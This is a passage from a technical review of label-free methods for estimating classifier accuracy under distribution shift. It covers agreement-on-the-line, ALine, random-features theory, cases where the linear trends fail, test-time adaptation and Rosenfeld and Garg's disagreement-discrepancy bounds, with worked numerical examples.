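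A rough way around this is to compare each method with ATC in the same study. ALine-D's average error on the eight shifts with strong trends was 21% lower than ATC's, FRAP's was 23% lower, and that of MOVAL's class-specific version of ATC was 20% lower. The models and shifts differ too much for these percentages to rank the three methods, but they don't suggest that the newer methods are much more accurate than ALine-D on shifts where agreement is on a line.

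## What theory says about when the lines match

ALine works only if the agreement line has nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line, and on CIFAR-10.2 the two lines did not quite match. No complete theory yet predicts when to expect such a mismatch for the networks people use in practice, but several theories explain parts of the pattern in simpler settings.

### Why accuracies fall on a line

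Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, showed that accuracies must lie close to a line if a more accurate model is rarely wrong where a less accurate one is right, and if the shift does not greatly change how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs. They checked the first condition on 66 ImageNet models. In every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of the images, and in 76% of pairs on less than 5%.

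Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right on every input that a weaker one gets right. The middle model gets an additional 10% of the ID inputs right, and the strongest gets another 10%. If each of these groups shrinks to 8% of the OOD inputs, OOD accuracy still rises in equal steps, so the three points lie on a line.

Neither condition is enough alone. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, the two groups make up 40% and 0% of the inputs after the shift, so the three models' accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%. In another, the shift is as mild as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, but the models make independent errors, and their accuracies change from 60%, 70% and 80% to about 65%, 57% and 83%.

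Miller and colleagues offer an explanation for the probit scale using two classes that each form a Gaussian cloud, with inputs scattered around a center in a bell curve. For a linear classifier, the probit of its accuracy is the distance from a cloud's center to the boundary between the classes, divided by the spread of the cloud. If a shift multiplies this distance by 0.7 for every such classifier and leaves the spread unchanged, it also multiplies their probit values by 0.7, so the classifiers fall on a line with slope 0.7.

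The probit scale may be less special than this suggests. A straight line on the probit scale fit the 66 ImageNet models with an R² of 0.998, but Mania and Sra got 0.997 on the ordinary scale by fitting a line made of two straight pieces.

These results concern accuracy, not agreement. If a stronger model is right wherever a weaker one is, the fraction of inputs that both get right equals the weaker model's accuracy. But the models also agree when they give the same wrong answer, and Mania and Sra's conditions do not limit how often that happens.

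### A network with a random first layer

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, calculated disagreement exactly for a simplified network called the random features model. Its first layer computes many random combinations of the input values and applies a simple nonlinear function to each. Training adjusts only the second layer, which outputs a weighted sum of the results.

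The correct answer is also a number, a weighted sum of the input values, and the training labels contain some added noise. The inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Fog, for example, reduces the variation between pixels. Disagreement is the average squared difference between two networks' outputs. (If the outputs could only be 0 or 1, this would be the ordinary disagreement rate.)

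Lee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

- **Independent disagreement**: the two networks have different training samples and different first-layer weights.
- **Shared-sample disagreement**: they have the same training sample but different first-layer weights, much like two training runs with different initializations.
- **Shared-weight disagreement**: they have the same first-layer weights but different training samples.

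Each point on the plot is now a network width, the number of units in the first layer. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) had already proved in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* that error follows an exact line in this model as the width changes, provided there are more trainable weights than training examples and no regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small). Lee and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions, independent and shared-sample disagreement also follow exact lines with the same slope as the error line. But the intercepts of the disagreement lines can differ from that of the error line, whereas Baek and colleagues observed matching intercepts.

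### Why the slopes match and the intercepts may not

With *n* training examples and *N* trainable weights, shared-sample disagreement (between networks trained on the same data) is a constant times *n*/(*N* − *n*), so very wide networks hardly disagree. The shift changes the constant but not the fraction. OOD disagreement is therefore a fixed multiple of ID disagreement, and the line relating them passes through the origin.

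Independent disagreement has an extra part that comes from the different training samples and doesn't depend on the width. Error has another such part:

error = squared bias + ½ × independent disagreement

Squared bias measures how far the average output over all training runs is from the correct answer. Width affects all three quantities only through *n*/(*N* − *n*), which gives them the same slope. The parts that don't depend on width set the intercepts, and the shift can multiply those parts by quite different factors.

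In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, half of the input directions have a variance of 4 that falls to 1, while the other half go from 1 to 4. With twice as many training examples as input dimensions and almost no noise, their formulas give these values:

| Quantity | *N* = 6*n*, ID | *N* = 6*n*, OOD | *N* = 11*n*, ID | *N* = 11*n*, OOD | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-sample disagreement | 0.203 | 0.260 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0 |
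| Independent disagreement | 0.299 | 0.399 | 0.197 | 0.269 | 0.017 |
| Error | 0.281 | 0.555 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.196 |

All three lines have a slope of about 1.28, but using the shared-sample line to predict the narrower network's OOD error gives 1.28 × 0.281 = 0.36, far below the true 0.555. Most of the gap comes from squared bias, which rises by a factor of 2.7, from 0.131 to 0.355. On ID data, the narrower network's error (0.281) is close to its independent disagreement (0.299), but the two are no longer close after the shift.

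An identity in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* shows why disagreement does not reveal bias. The squared difference between two predictions is twice the sum of their squared errors, minus four times the squared error of their average. If two models predict 3 and 5 and the correct answer is 10, their squared errors are 49 and 25, and their average prediction of 4 has a squared error of 36. The squared difference is therefore 2 × 74 − 4 × 36 = 4. If the correct answer were 4, the squared errors would be only 1, 1 and 0, but the squared difference would still be 4.

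### What determines the slope

With primes marking the values after the shift, the slope is

*a* = ρ′(ω′ + *I*′) / ρ(ω + *I*)

Here ρ is the strength of the linear part of the first layer's response, and ω is the relative size of its nonlinear part. *I* is an average of the input variance over all directions, with less weight on directions that vary a lot in the training data.

The formula is simpler for ReLU, a common nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, ρ is ¼ both before and after the shift, so it cancels out, and ω is about 0.36 times the average variance. The slope is then a weighted average of the input variance after the shift, divided by the same weighted average before it. In the example above, the total variance does not change, but the slope exceeds 1 because the directions that gain variance have more weight.

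If there is no shift, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are equal, so the slope is 1, and the intercepts are zero. If the shift doubles the variance in every direction, the slope for ReLU is 2 and all three lines still coincide, because the networks' outputs and the correct answers grow by the same factor. The intercepts can differ only when the shift changes the variance more in some directions than in others.

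Baek and colleagues recount a similar condition from Miller and colleagues, whose analysis predicts an accuracy line when the covariances before and after the shift are the same up to a constant factor. This is why the earlier experiments with noisy CIFAR-10 pictures included noise that matched the pictures' covariance.

### When the line disappears

The exact line depends on a quantity that Lee and colleagues call κ, which summarizes how the trained network responds to the covariance of its training data. When a network has more weights than training examples and no regularization, κ is the same for every width, so the slope is too.

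People often train networks with regularization, which makes κ depend on the width and the line only approximate. Lee and colleagues proved an upper bound on the deviation from the line, and this bound shrinks to zero as the penalty does. With fewer weights than examples, κ depends on the width even without regularization, so there is no common slope and the linear trend disappears.

Shared-weight disagreement does not follow a line even under the best conditions. It has two parts that vary differently with network width, and the shift multiplies them by different factors, so no single slope and intercept can describe networks of all widths. On this theory, a user who wants a straight agreement line would do better to vary the initialization than to fix it and vary the data.

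### Tests on real pictures

Lee and colleagues tested the theory by training random features models with 3,000 to 49,000 trainable weights on 1,000 images. They used corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and tissue slides from two of the Camelyon17 hospitals. Each task had two classes, labeled 0 and 1. They calculated the slope from the covariances of the images before and after the shift, but fitted the intercept of the error line because the intercept depends on the unknown noise level.

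Shared-sample disagreement was linear on all three datasets, although the images are not Gaussian and their labels are not weighted sums of pixel values. Error had no clear linear trend, especially on Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues attribute this to concept shift, which can change error but not disagreement.

That explanation applies less obviously to fog, which does not change what a picture shows. A weighted sum of the pixels may instead only approximate the labels, and the best weights may be different for foggy pictures.

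The result is in tension with Baek and colleagues' observation that when accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either, as happened on Camelyon17. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Lee and colleagues compared numerical outputs by squared difference, whereas Baek and colleagues compared class labels on the probit scale. The random features models differed only in width, while Baek and colleagues' networks varied in architecture and learned their own features. Models as similar as the random features models may fall on a line more easily.

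For deep classifiers, Baek and colleagues' measurements are the more direct evidence. But the random features experiments show that agreement can follow a line when accuracy does not. A good linear fit for agreement is therefore weaker evidence that accuracy follows a line than a bad fit is that it does not.

### Common and rare features

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) tried to explain, without assuming calibration, why disagreement roughly equals error by studying the features that networks learn. They defined a network's features as the main patterns of variation in its last internal layer, then matched these patterns across 20 ResNet18 networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10.

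A few features were very common and many were rare, and more networks learned the common ones. Networks that shared more features tended to make more of the same mistakes. Pictures on which the networks confidently agreed generally contained fewer features. This contradicts Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, which Jiang and colleagues had considered promising in 2021. In that theory, the pictures that every network gets right are those with all the features of their class.

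Jiang, Baek and Kolter turned these observations into a simple two-class model:

1. Each input contains either a few common features or a larger number of rare ones.
2. Each network learns a limited number of features, with common ones more likely.
3. A network is right if it has learned at least one of the input's features, and otherwise guesses.
4. If two networks both have to guess, they usually guess alike if they share any features.

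With their default settings, the formulas give an accuracy of about 84% and an agreement of about 88%. Changing the size of the network or the share of inputs with common features keeps the two close. They separate if only the number of rare features changes, but stay close if the number of common features changes in proportion.

Under the model, merging classes should not affect the gap between accuracy and agreement. Jiang, Baek and Kolter confirmed this by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, three and two. Agreement was 0.04 to 0.05 above accuracy every time. Changing the mix of pictures should affect the gap, so they sorted the pictures by how blue they were and trained separate networks on each fifth. The gap then ranged from 0.05 to 0.10. The largest gap was double the original one, even though each group's test pictures came from the same source as its training pictures. The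 three researchers call these differences drastic, which seems too strong. They left agreement-on-the-line itself to future work.

### Noise in the labels

When labels are noisy, even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong, and disagreement also leaves out this minimum error. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) proved that disagreement between models trained on independent samples tracks excess error, the error above this minimum, as long as most training runs give the best possible answer on each input.

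In one artificial task, random flips made 15% of the labels wrong. With 4,096 training examples, nearest-neighbor classifiers disagreed on 30% of inputs and were wrong on 27%, because they copy the noise. Random forests, which average out the noise, disagreed on only 1.4% of inputs but were wrong on 15.4%.

The two lines can also differ when OOD labels are noisier than ID labels, because the extra noise lowers the measured accuracy of every reasonably good model but does not change agreement.

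### From simple models to real classifiers

The random features theory makes the matching intercepts of real networks more puzzling. Its error and disagreement lines coincide only if squared bias changes in step with disagreement, and there is no general reason why it should. Yet Baek and colleagues found nearly matching intercepts on several shifts. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter's 2025 theory does cover classification, but only by linear models on Gaussian data.

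It is also unclear why separately designed networks make such similar mistakes. Mania and Sra ask whether the cause is the training data, the type of model or something else. The only model they knew to be unusually robust on ImageNet-V2 was CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. They guessed that its answers differ from those of earlier models. The size of its training set cannot fully explain its robustness, since several other models trained on datasets larger than ImageNet were not significantly more robust on ImageNet-V2.

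## Shifts on which the prediction fails

### When the correct answers change

Swapping the labels of a two-class task, as in the example of relabeled cats and dogs, turns an accuracy of *p* into 1 − *p* without affecting agreement. If the inputs don't change, every pair of models has the same agreement before and after, so all the agreement points lie on the diagonal. The accuracies also lie on a line, but its slope is −1, because the probit of 1 − *p* is minus the probit of *p*. ALine-S would predict 95% for a model whose accuracy has fallen to 5%. If the swap is added to another shift with slope *a* and intercept *b*, the agreement line keeps those values, but the accuracy line has slope −*a* and intercept −*b*.

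Milder changes cause smaller errors of the same kind. If a revised rule reverses the correct answer for a random 10% of inputs, a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, while agreement again stays the same.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no label-free method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a user knows everything about the ID data and exactly how often each OOD input occurs. The user can work out the OOD accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this information, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves a single possible rule linking OOD inputs to labels. If two rules remain possible and they label some inputs differently, a classifier that follows one of them on those inputs will be more accurate if that rule is the true one, and the user cannot tell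 whether it is.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with Gaussian data, but a simpler, invented example also shows it. In the training data, half of the patients have flu. Of the patients with flu, 80% have a fever, as do 40% of those without flu. A classifier that diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever is right for 70% of patients. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 72%.

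- Flu may have become more common (label shift). In that case 80% of patients now have it, and the classifier's accuracy rises to 76%.
- Fever may have become more common while indicating flu as reliably as before (covariate shift). In that case the accuracy falls to 69%.

The unlabeled data are identical in both cases, and so are the answers of every classifier. No measure of agreement can tell them apart.

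Baek and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A strong agreement line shows only that the models' answers changed in a regular way, so the user has to judge from knowledge of the data whether the correct answers stayed the same. Assuming they did is safe for images taken through a foggy lens but risky for fraud detection after criminals change tactics.

### When better models do worse

Even when the shift leaves the labeling rule unchanged, a model can gain ID accuracy from a cue that misleads it on OOD data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two classes that usually appear against different backgrounds, with the backgrounds swapped after the shift. The more a model relies on the background, the higher its ID accuracy and the lower its OOD accuracy.

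A large earlier comparison by Wenzel and others had found several results besides rising lines. In some tasks, models with nearly the same ID accuracy differed widely on OOD data, which gives a vertical line. In others, every model did badly on OOD data, or the points formed no pattern. Wenzel and others never saw a falling line, and Teney and colleagues suspected that the choice of models was the reason.

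One study compared ID and OOD accuracy on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides where the OOD slides come from a new hospital. It took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the final layer of each with ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. It also trained final layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the layers in each group to rely on different features. For nearly every one of the ten networks, the models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The penalized models made this trend much clearer, and in some plots OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

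When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten epochs and pooled all ten networks, the plot showed a vertical line like the one in the earlier study instead of the falling trends. Adding more architectures might not have revealed the trends, because different architectures often share the same biases. Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five further datasets, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say how common the problem is.

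The trend can also be curved. Liang and others studied changes in the mix of subgroups and found that the correlation was negative for some models and positive for others, with a turning point between them.

Sanyal and colleagues found that label noise can change the correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy from positive to negative. They colored handwritten digits so that color was correlated with class, corrupted some of the training labels, and trained networks until they fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker correlation between color and class. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but with more noise, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

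They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite images, where the region of the world was a clue to the class and the label noise rate was 0.5. The trend was negative for networks that memorized the noisy labels. It stayed positive, though weaker than without noise, for networks that stopped training early or were otherwise unable to fit all the labels. Without label noise, misleading clues did not reverse the trend.

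Sanyal and colleagues' explanation is that a model memorizes wrong labels by giving small weights to many irrelevant features. These weights may do little harm on ID data, but their effects can add up to a large change when a shift moves all those features. Suppose a linear classifier uses *m* irrelevant features, each with weight 0.1, and the shift moves each of them by −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The score then drops by 0.05*m* on average. If every correct positive answer has a score of at most 2, their bound guarantees that the shift overturns any such answer with a probability of at least 22% for *m* = 50 and 99% for *m* = 100.

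More training data doesn't necessarily help, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset. In simulations with a linear classifier and noisy labels, a larger training set increased in-distribution accuracy but reduced out-of-distribution accuracy.

All of these results concern accuracy. Baek and colleagues left curved and negative trends for future study, so it is unclear whether agreement follows them.

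### Falling trends inside a rising one

OOD accuracy can also rise with ID accuracy across a whole dataset but fall on a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a program to search OOD datasets for the examples that make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy as low as possible. They used hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and tested each subset on models not used in the search.

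The table shows the largest subset they found in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| OOD data | Examples | Subset with a falling trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
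| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole set and −0.60 on the subset, even though the subset contains most of the images. This can happen if accuracy varies much more on the remaining images. For example, if the best model is 3 points worse than the weakest on 77% of the images but 30 points better on the other 23%, it is 4.6 points better overall.

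A search like this will find some unfavorable examples in almost any dataset, so the large subsets are more concerning than the smallest ones. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The selected subsets also made sense to a human observer. For example, the wildlife subset excluded centered bobcats in daylight and included partly hidden ones and infrared shots.

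ALine's estimate could be accurate for such a dataset overall but wrong for someone whose images resemble the subset. Measuring agreement on a subset requires no labels, but Salaudeen and colleagues needed OOD labels to identify which examples belonged in it.

The benchmarks may also make a linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data look more common than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a benchmark that really tests whether models rely on misleading cues should not show a strong positive relationship of this kind, yet most of the popular ones do. If so, agreement-based methods have mostly been tested on shifts that suit them.

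### When the class frequencies change

Pure label shift changes how common each class is, but within each class, a model's accuracy and the agreement between two models stay the same. If the models share more of their mistakes in one class than in another, the shift can change the relationship between overall accuracy and overall agreement.

In an invented example, two models are each right on 95% of a common class and agree on 95% of it. On a rare class, each is right on only 60%, but they agree on 90% because they usually make the same mistakes.

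| Share of the rare class | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 92.5% |

Accuracy falls by 14 points and agreement by only two.

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) came close to testing this on microscope images of white blood cells. They compared 15 encoders, pre-trained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Without changing the encoders, they trained a simple classifier on top of each with images from one source, then applied it to images from other scanners and laboratories. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for five cell types, which gives rare types as much weight as common ones.

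In-distribution scores were a poor guide to which encoder to use. All 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on in-distribution images but lost 34% to 72% of that score on out-of-distribution images. The encoder with the best in-distribution score came tenth on the dataset with the largest shift.

Choosing an encoder by agreement worked much better than choosing one by ID accuracy. One method chose the encoder whose answers agreed most with those of the others on the new images. The other, a simplified relative of ALine, multiplied each encoder's ID accuracy by the ratio of its OOD agreement to its ID agreement. Sharma and Tapadiva measured regret, the difference in macro-F1 between the best encoder and the one a method selects. Both methods had a regret of 0.051, compared with 0.235 for choosing by ID accuracy.

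However, they measured this only on samples with equal numbers of each cell type, whereas neutrophils dominate real blood samples. They did not test the agreement-based methods on skewed samples.

Good results on balanced samples may not carry over to skewed ones. Another method, which chose the encoder whose predictions were spread most evenly over the cell types, did even better on balanced samples, with zero regret. On samples with realistic or otherwise skewed frequencies, its regret rose to between 0.25 and 0.37, worse than choosing by ID accuracy. The method penalized accurate encoders, which should label most cells "neutrophil" when most of the sample is neutrophils.

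Sharma and Tapadiva suspect that agreement may have a similar weakness. One possible problem is that agreement can be high even when a classifier fails on all the rare cells, which may be the ones a doctor is looking for. If 80% of the cells are neutrophils, a classifier that always answers "neutrophil" agrees with a perfect classifier 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.18.

### When models share a shortcut

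Models trained on the same data often learn the same shortcut, and when it stops working, they can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose some models classify pictures of cows and camels using only the background, predicting a cow for grass and a camel for sand. This rule is correct for 95% of ID pictures but only 30% of OOD pictures. Some models misread the background more often than others, and those mistakes are independent between models. The table shows the agreement between two equally reliable models.

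| Background recognized | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Agreement, both ID and OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.0% | 38.0% | 68.0% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 34.0% | 82.0% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 30.8% | 96.1% |

Every pair of models agrees equally often before and after the shift, so the pairs fall exactly on a line with slope 1 and intercept 0. Both versions of ALine would therefore predict unchanged accuracy, including 93.2% for the last model, whose true accuracy is 30.8%. As in the example of swapped labels, the agreement line does not show that the prediction will fail, but here the correct answers never changed.

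Real models usually combine shortcuts with better evidence, which can make the problem less severe. Garg and colleagues analyzed a task in which each input has a reliable feature of varying strength and a shortcut that usually points to the right class. A linear classifier that uses both is wrong only when the shortcut points to the wrong class and the reliable feature is too weak to compensate. If one such classifier is wrong on 50% of the inputs with a misleading shortcut and another on 40%, the first is also wrong on every input that the second gets wrong.

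| Inputs with a misleading shortcut | Errors of the two classifiers | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (ID) | 2.5% and 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 70% (OOD) | 35% and 28% | 7% |

Naive agreement gives an OOD error estimate of 7%, but the true average is 31.5%. Error and disagreement both grew by a factor of 14 from ID to OOD, so multiplying the ID error by the growth in disagreement would give the exact OOD error. ALine does something similar on the probit scale, so it can still work when models share a shortcut, as long as their errors and disagreements grow together.

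Garg and colleagues confirmed experimentally that naive agreement can fail badly. When classifiers of handwritten digits were tested on other digit datasets, its accuracy estimate was off by 24.4 points. On Amazon reviews it was off by 17.9 points, while average confidence after temperature scaling was off by only 2.4.

Every method tested had difficulty with unfamiliar subgroups. In four tasks built from ImageNet, the test pictures showed kinds of animals or objects that were missing from the training data, as if a "dog" class contained new breeds. Naive agreement was off by 21 to 30 points on these tasks, compared with 10 to 17 on shifted pictures of familiar kinds. ATC did better, but its best version was still off by 7 to 18 points. The models' reliance on the same shortcuts may explain only part of these errors.

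### Adapting the models to the new data

For some shifts, changing the models can restore the lines. Kim and colleagues studied test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network to unlabeled OOD inputs. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal signals using averages stored during training. The simplest adaptation method replaces these averages with ones from the new data. A method called TENT also adjusts the layers' other settings to make the network's answers more confident.

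Adaptation methods were designed to improve accuracy, but they also strengthened the linear trends in agreement and accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested seven of these methods on nine kinds of shift with more than 40 architectures. On Camelyon17, adaptation raised R² from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement and from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy. Where both trends were already strong, they stayed strong even when adaptation made the networks less accurate.

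The table shows the mean error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, before and after TENT.

| OOD data | ALine-D before | ALine-D after | ATC before | ATC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 5.87 | 0.77 | 8.31 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR100-C | 7.22 | 0.88 | 5.05 | 6.60 |
| ImageNet-C | 5.95 | 4.57 | 3.95 | 5.98 |
| Camelyon17 | 13.46 | 2.27 | 14.91 | 3.00 |
| iWildCam | 2.82 | 2.96 | 7.12 | 5.44 |

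The improvement is large on three of the five datasets, modest on ImageNet-C, and absent on iWildCam. On ImageNet-C, ATC on the original networks was more accurate than ALine-D on the adapted ones.

Kim and colleagues explain the straighter lines with the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, which gives an exact accuracy line if the shift rescales the class centers and the spread around them without changing their directions. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise, they compared these directions in the last internal layer before and after the shift, using a similarity score that is 1 when the directions match. Without adaptation, the score was 0.69 for the centers and 0.75 for the spread. After adaptation with TENT, the scores were 0.99 and 0.97. The Gaussian model then predicted a slope of 0.753, close to the observed 0.778.

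This accounts for the accuracy line but not the matching agreement line, which Kim and colleagues did not try to explain. Models can also lose much of their accuracy under a shift even when the line is straighter. With one kind of noise on ImageNet pictures, the trend after adaptation was nearly perfectly linear, but OOD accuracy was still about 40 points below ID accuracy.

The repair works best for networks with batch normalization. Methods for networks with layer normalization, a common alternative that stores no averages from the training data, strengthened the lines less consistently. T3A, which adapts only the final classifier, reached an R² of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement on the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. Users also need to run ID data through the adapted networks, though using 5% of the original ID data was nearly as precise as using all of it.

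Adaptation can make a model worse when class frequencies change. Sharma and Tapadiva tried two methods on their blood-cell images in 18 combinations of dataset and class frequencies. Rescaling the encoder's outputs with averages from the new images, which resembles the simplest method above, reduced the average macro-F1 in 6 of the 18. SHOT, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues had used successfully, reduced it in 10. The averages used for rescaling mostly reflect the most common cell type, so rescaling partly removes the differences between cell types instead of those between scanners.

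Sharma and Tapadiva avoided this by averaging within each predicted cell type and then weighting every type equally, which improved the average score in all 18 combinations. They measured the effect on macro-F1, so it is still unknown whether this version also straightens agreement lines.

### What the linearity check catches

A weak agreement line correctly indicates scattered accuracies on Camelyon17 and on the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. But one line can be stronger than the other. On the noisy pictures, Kim and colleagues' table gives networks with layer normalization an R² of 0.56 for accuracy and 0.86 for agreement, and networks without any normalization 0.29 and 0.71, so a user who saw only the agreement would be too confident. The table's columns may be swapped, however, because the paper's text and table give the two values for the standard networks in opposite orders. With T3A, agreement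 was the weaker of the two, and a user might needlessly reject a fairly good accuracy trend.

The check cannot detect a change in the correct answers, and it can miss a shortcut that all the models share, because agreement may stay regular in both cases. It also misses opposite trends within a dataset if the overall line is straight. Its reliability under label shift is largely untested. Adaptation doesn't make changed answers detectable, since it uses no labels either.

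Labeling a small random sample of OOD inputs would expose the worst of these failures. With 100 labels, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the predicted 93% in the cow and camel example from the true 31%. A sample this size is too small to detect the errors of one or two points that ALine makes when it works, and it would not reveal that better models do worse on a hidden part of the data.

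## Accuracy bounds from a model trained to disagree

Models that share a shortcut, like those in the cow and camel example, can keep agreeing after it stops working. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead trained a second model, called the critic, to agree with the evaluated model on ID data and disagree with it on OOD data. If training succeeds, the critic fits the ID data about as well as the evaluated model does, and if the critic were right on the OOD data, the evaluated model would often be wrong there. If training fails, the evaluated model is more likely to be accurate. The method gives a lower bound on accuracy instead of a best guess.

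### The bound, term by term

The disagreement discrepancy of two models is their disagreement rate on OOD data minus their disagreement rate on ID data. A model's error rate is its disagreement rate with the correct labels, so the true labeling rule can take the place of the second model:

OOD error = ID error + disagreement discrepancy between the model and the true rule

This holds by definition, but nobody can measure the last term without OOD labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy between the model and the critic. With probability at least 1 − δ,

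OOD error ≤ *e* + (*d*′ − *d*) + √[½ ln(1/δ) × (1/*n*′ + 4/*n*)]

- *e* is the model's error on held-out labeled ID examples.
- *d*′ and *d* are the rates at which the critic disagrees with the model on held-out OOD and ID inputs.
- The square root corrects for sampling luck with *n* ID and *n*′ OOD examples. ID examples have a larger weight because each one affects both *e* and *d*.

Suppose a model classifies pictures of cows and camels by the background alone and always identifies the background correctly. Its accuracy is 95% on ID pictures and 30% on OOD pictures. A critic that classifies by the animal's shape disagrees with the model on 5% of the ID pictures and 70% of the OOD pictures, a discrepancy of 65 points. With 5,000 held-out pictures from each source and δ = 0.01, the correction is 4.8 points. The bound on the error is 5 + 65 + 4.8 = 74.8%, so the model's accuracy should be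 at least 25.2%, whereas ALine would predict 95%.

The correction shrinks as the samples grow, but it can dominate when they are small. Some of Rosenfeld and Garg's OOD datasets had as few as 68 images, which would raise the correction in this example to about 19 points.

### The assumption about the true rule

The bound requires the critic's discrepancy with the model to be at least as large as the true rule's. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because they train the critic to make this particular model fail, whereas the true rule is fixed and was not chosen for that purpose.

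If the critic could be any function, the assumption would hold but the bound would usually be useless. A critic that can tell OOD pictures from ID pictures could agree with the model on every ID picture and disagree on every OOD picture, and the bound would allow an error of 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use only linear critics, which take either the evaluated network's last internal features or its raw class scores as input. Earlier studies found that linear functions of such features can stay accurate after a shift, so a linear critic may be able to represent a rule close to the true one.

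The assumption can fail if the network has discarded the relevant information. If the features in the cow and camel example record only grass or sand, and grass is equally common in the two sets of pictures, every possible critic disagrees with the model equally often on the two sets. The discrepancy is then zero and the bound on the error is 9.8%, although the true error is 70%.

Domain-adversarial training makes this kind of failure more likely. It trains a network so that its features cannot be used to tell whether an input is ID or OOD. But a successful critic would provide a way to tell, because an input on which it contradicts the model is probably OOD. In the example, labeling inputs as OOD when the two disagree would correctly sort 82.5% of an equal mix of ID and OOD pictures. This training therefore also limits the critic's discrepancy, whether or not the network is accurate on the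 new data.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, with networks trained in several ways. The table leaves out domain-adversarial networks. An estimate is safe if it is no higher than the true accuracy. The last two columns are in percentage points. COT estimates accuracy by comparing a model's output probabilities on the new data with the mix of correct labels in the ID data.

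| Method | Safe estimates | Average distance from true accuracy | Average excess when too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| DoC | 17% | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| ATC | 29% | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| COT | 26% | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 | none |
| Critic on raw scores | 99% | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Critic on raw scores, no sampling correction | 76% | 8.9 | 7.7 |

An unbiased point estimate should be too high about half the time, but ATC was too high 71% of the time. Its overestimates tended to be larger when the true accuracy was low, which is when they would do the most harm. The critic bound on raw scores almost always held, but its average distance from the true accuracy was more than twice ATC's.

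For domain-adversarial networks, the bound on raw scores avoided overestimating accuracy in only 75% of cases, though ATC did so in just 13%. When the bound was too high, it was off by 4.8 points on average, about half as much as ATC.

With OOD labels, one can sometimes prove that the assumption was true, because sampling luck cannot explain a measured error that is far enough below the bound. Among shifts with at least 500 OOD test images, Rosenfeld and Garg could prove the assumption for 56% with critics on features and 26% with critics on raw scores, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The remaining cases are inconclusive.

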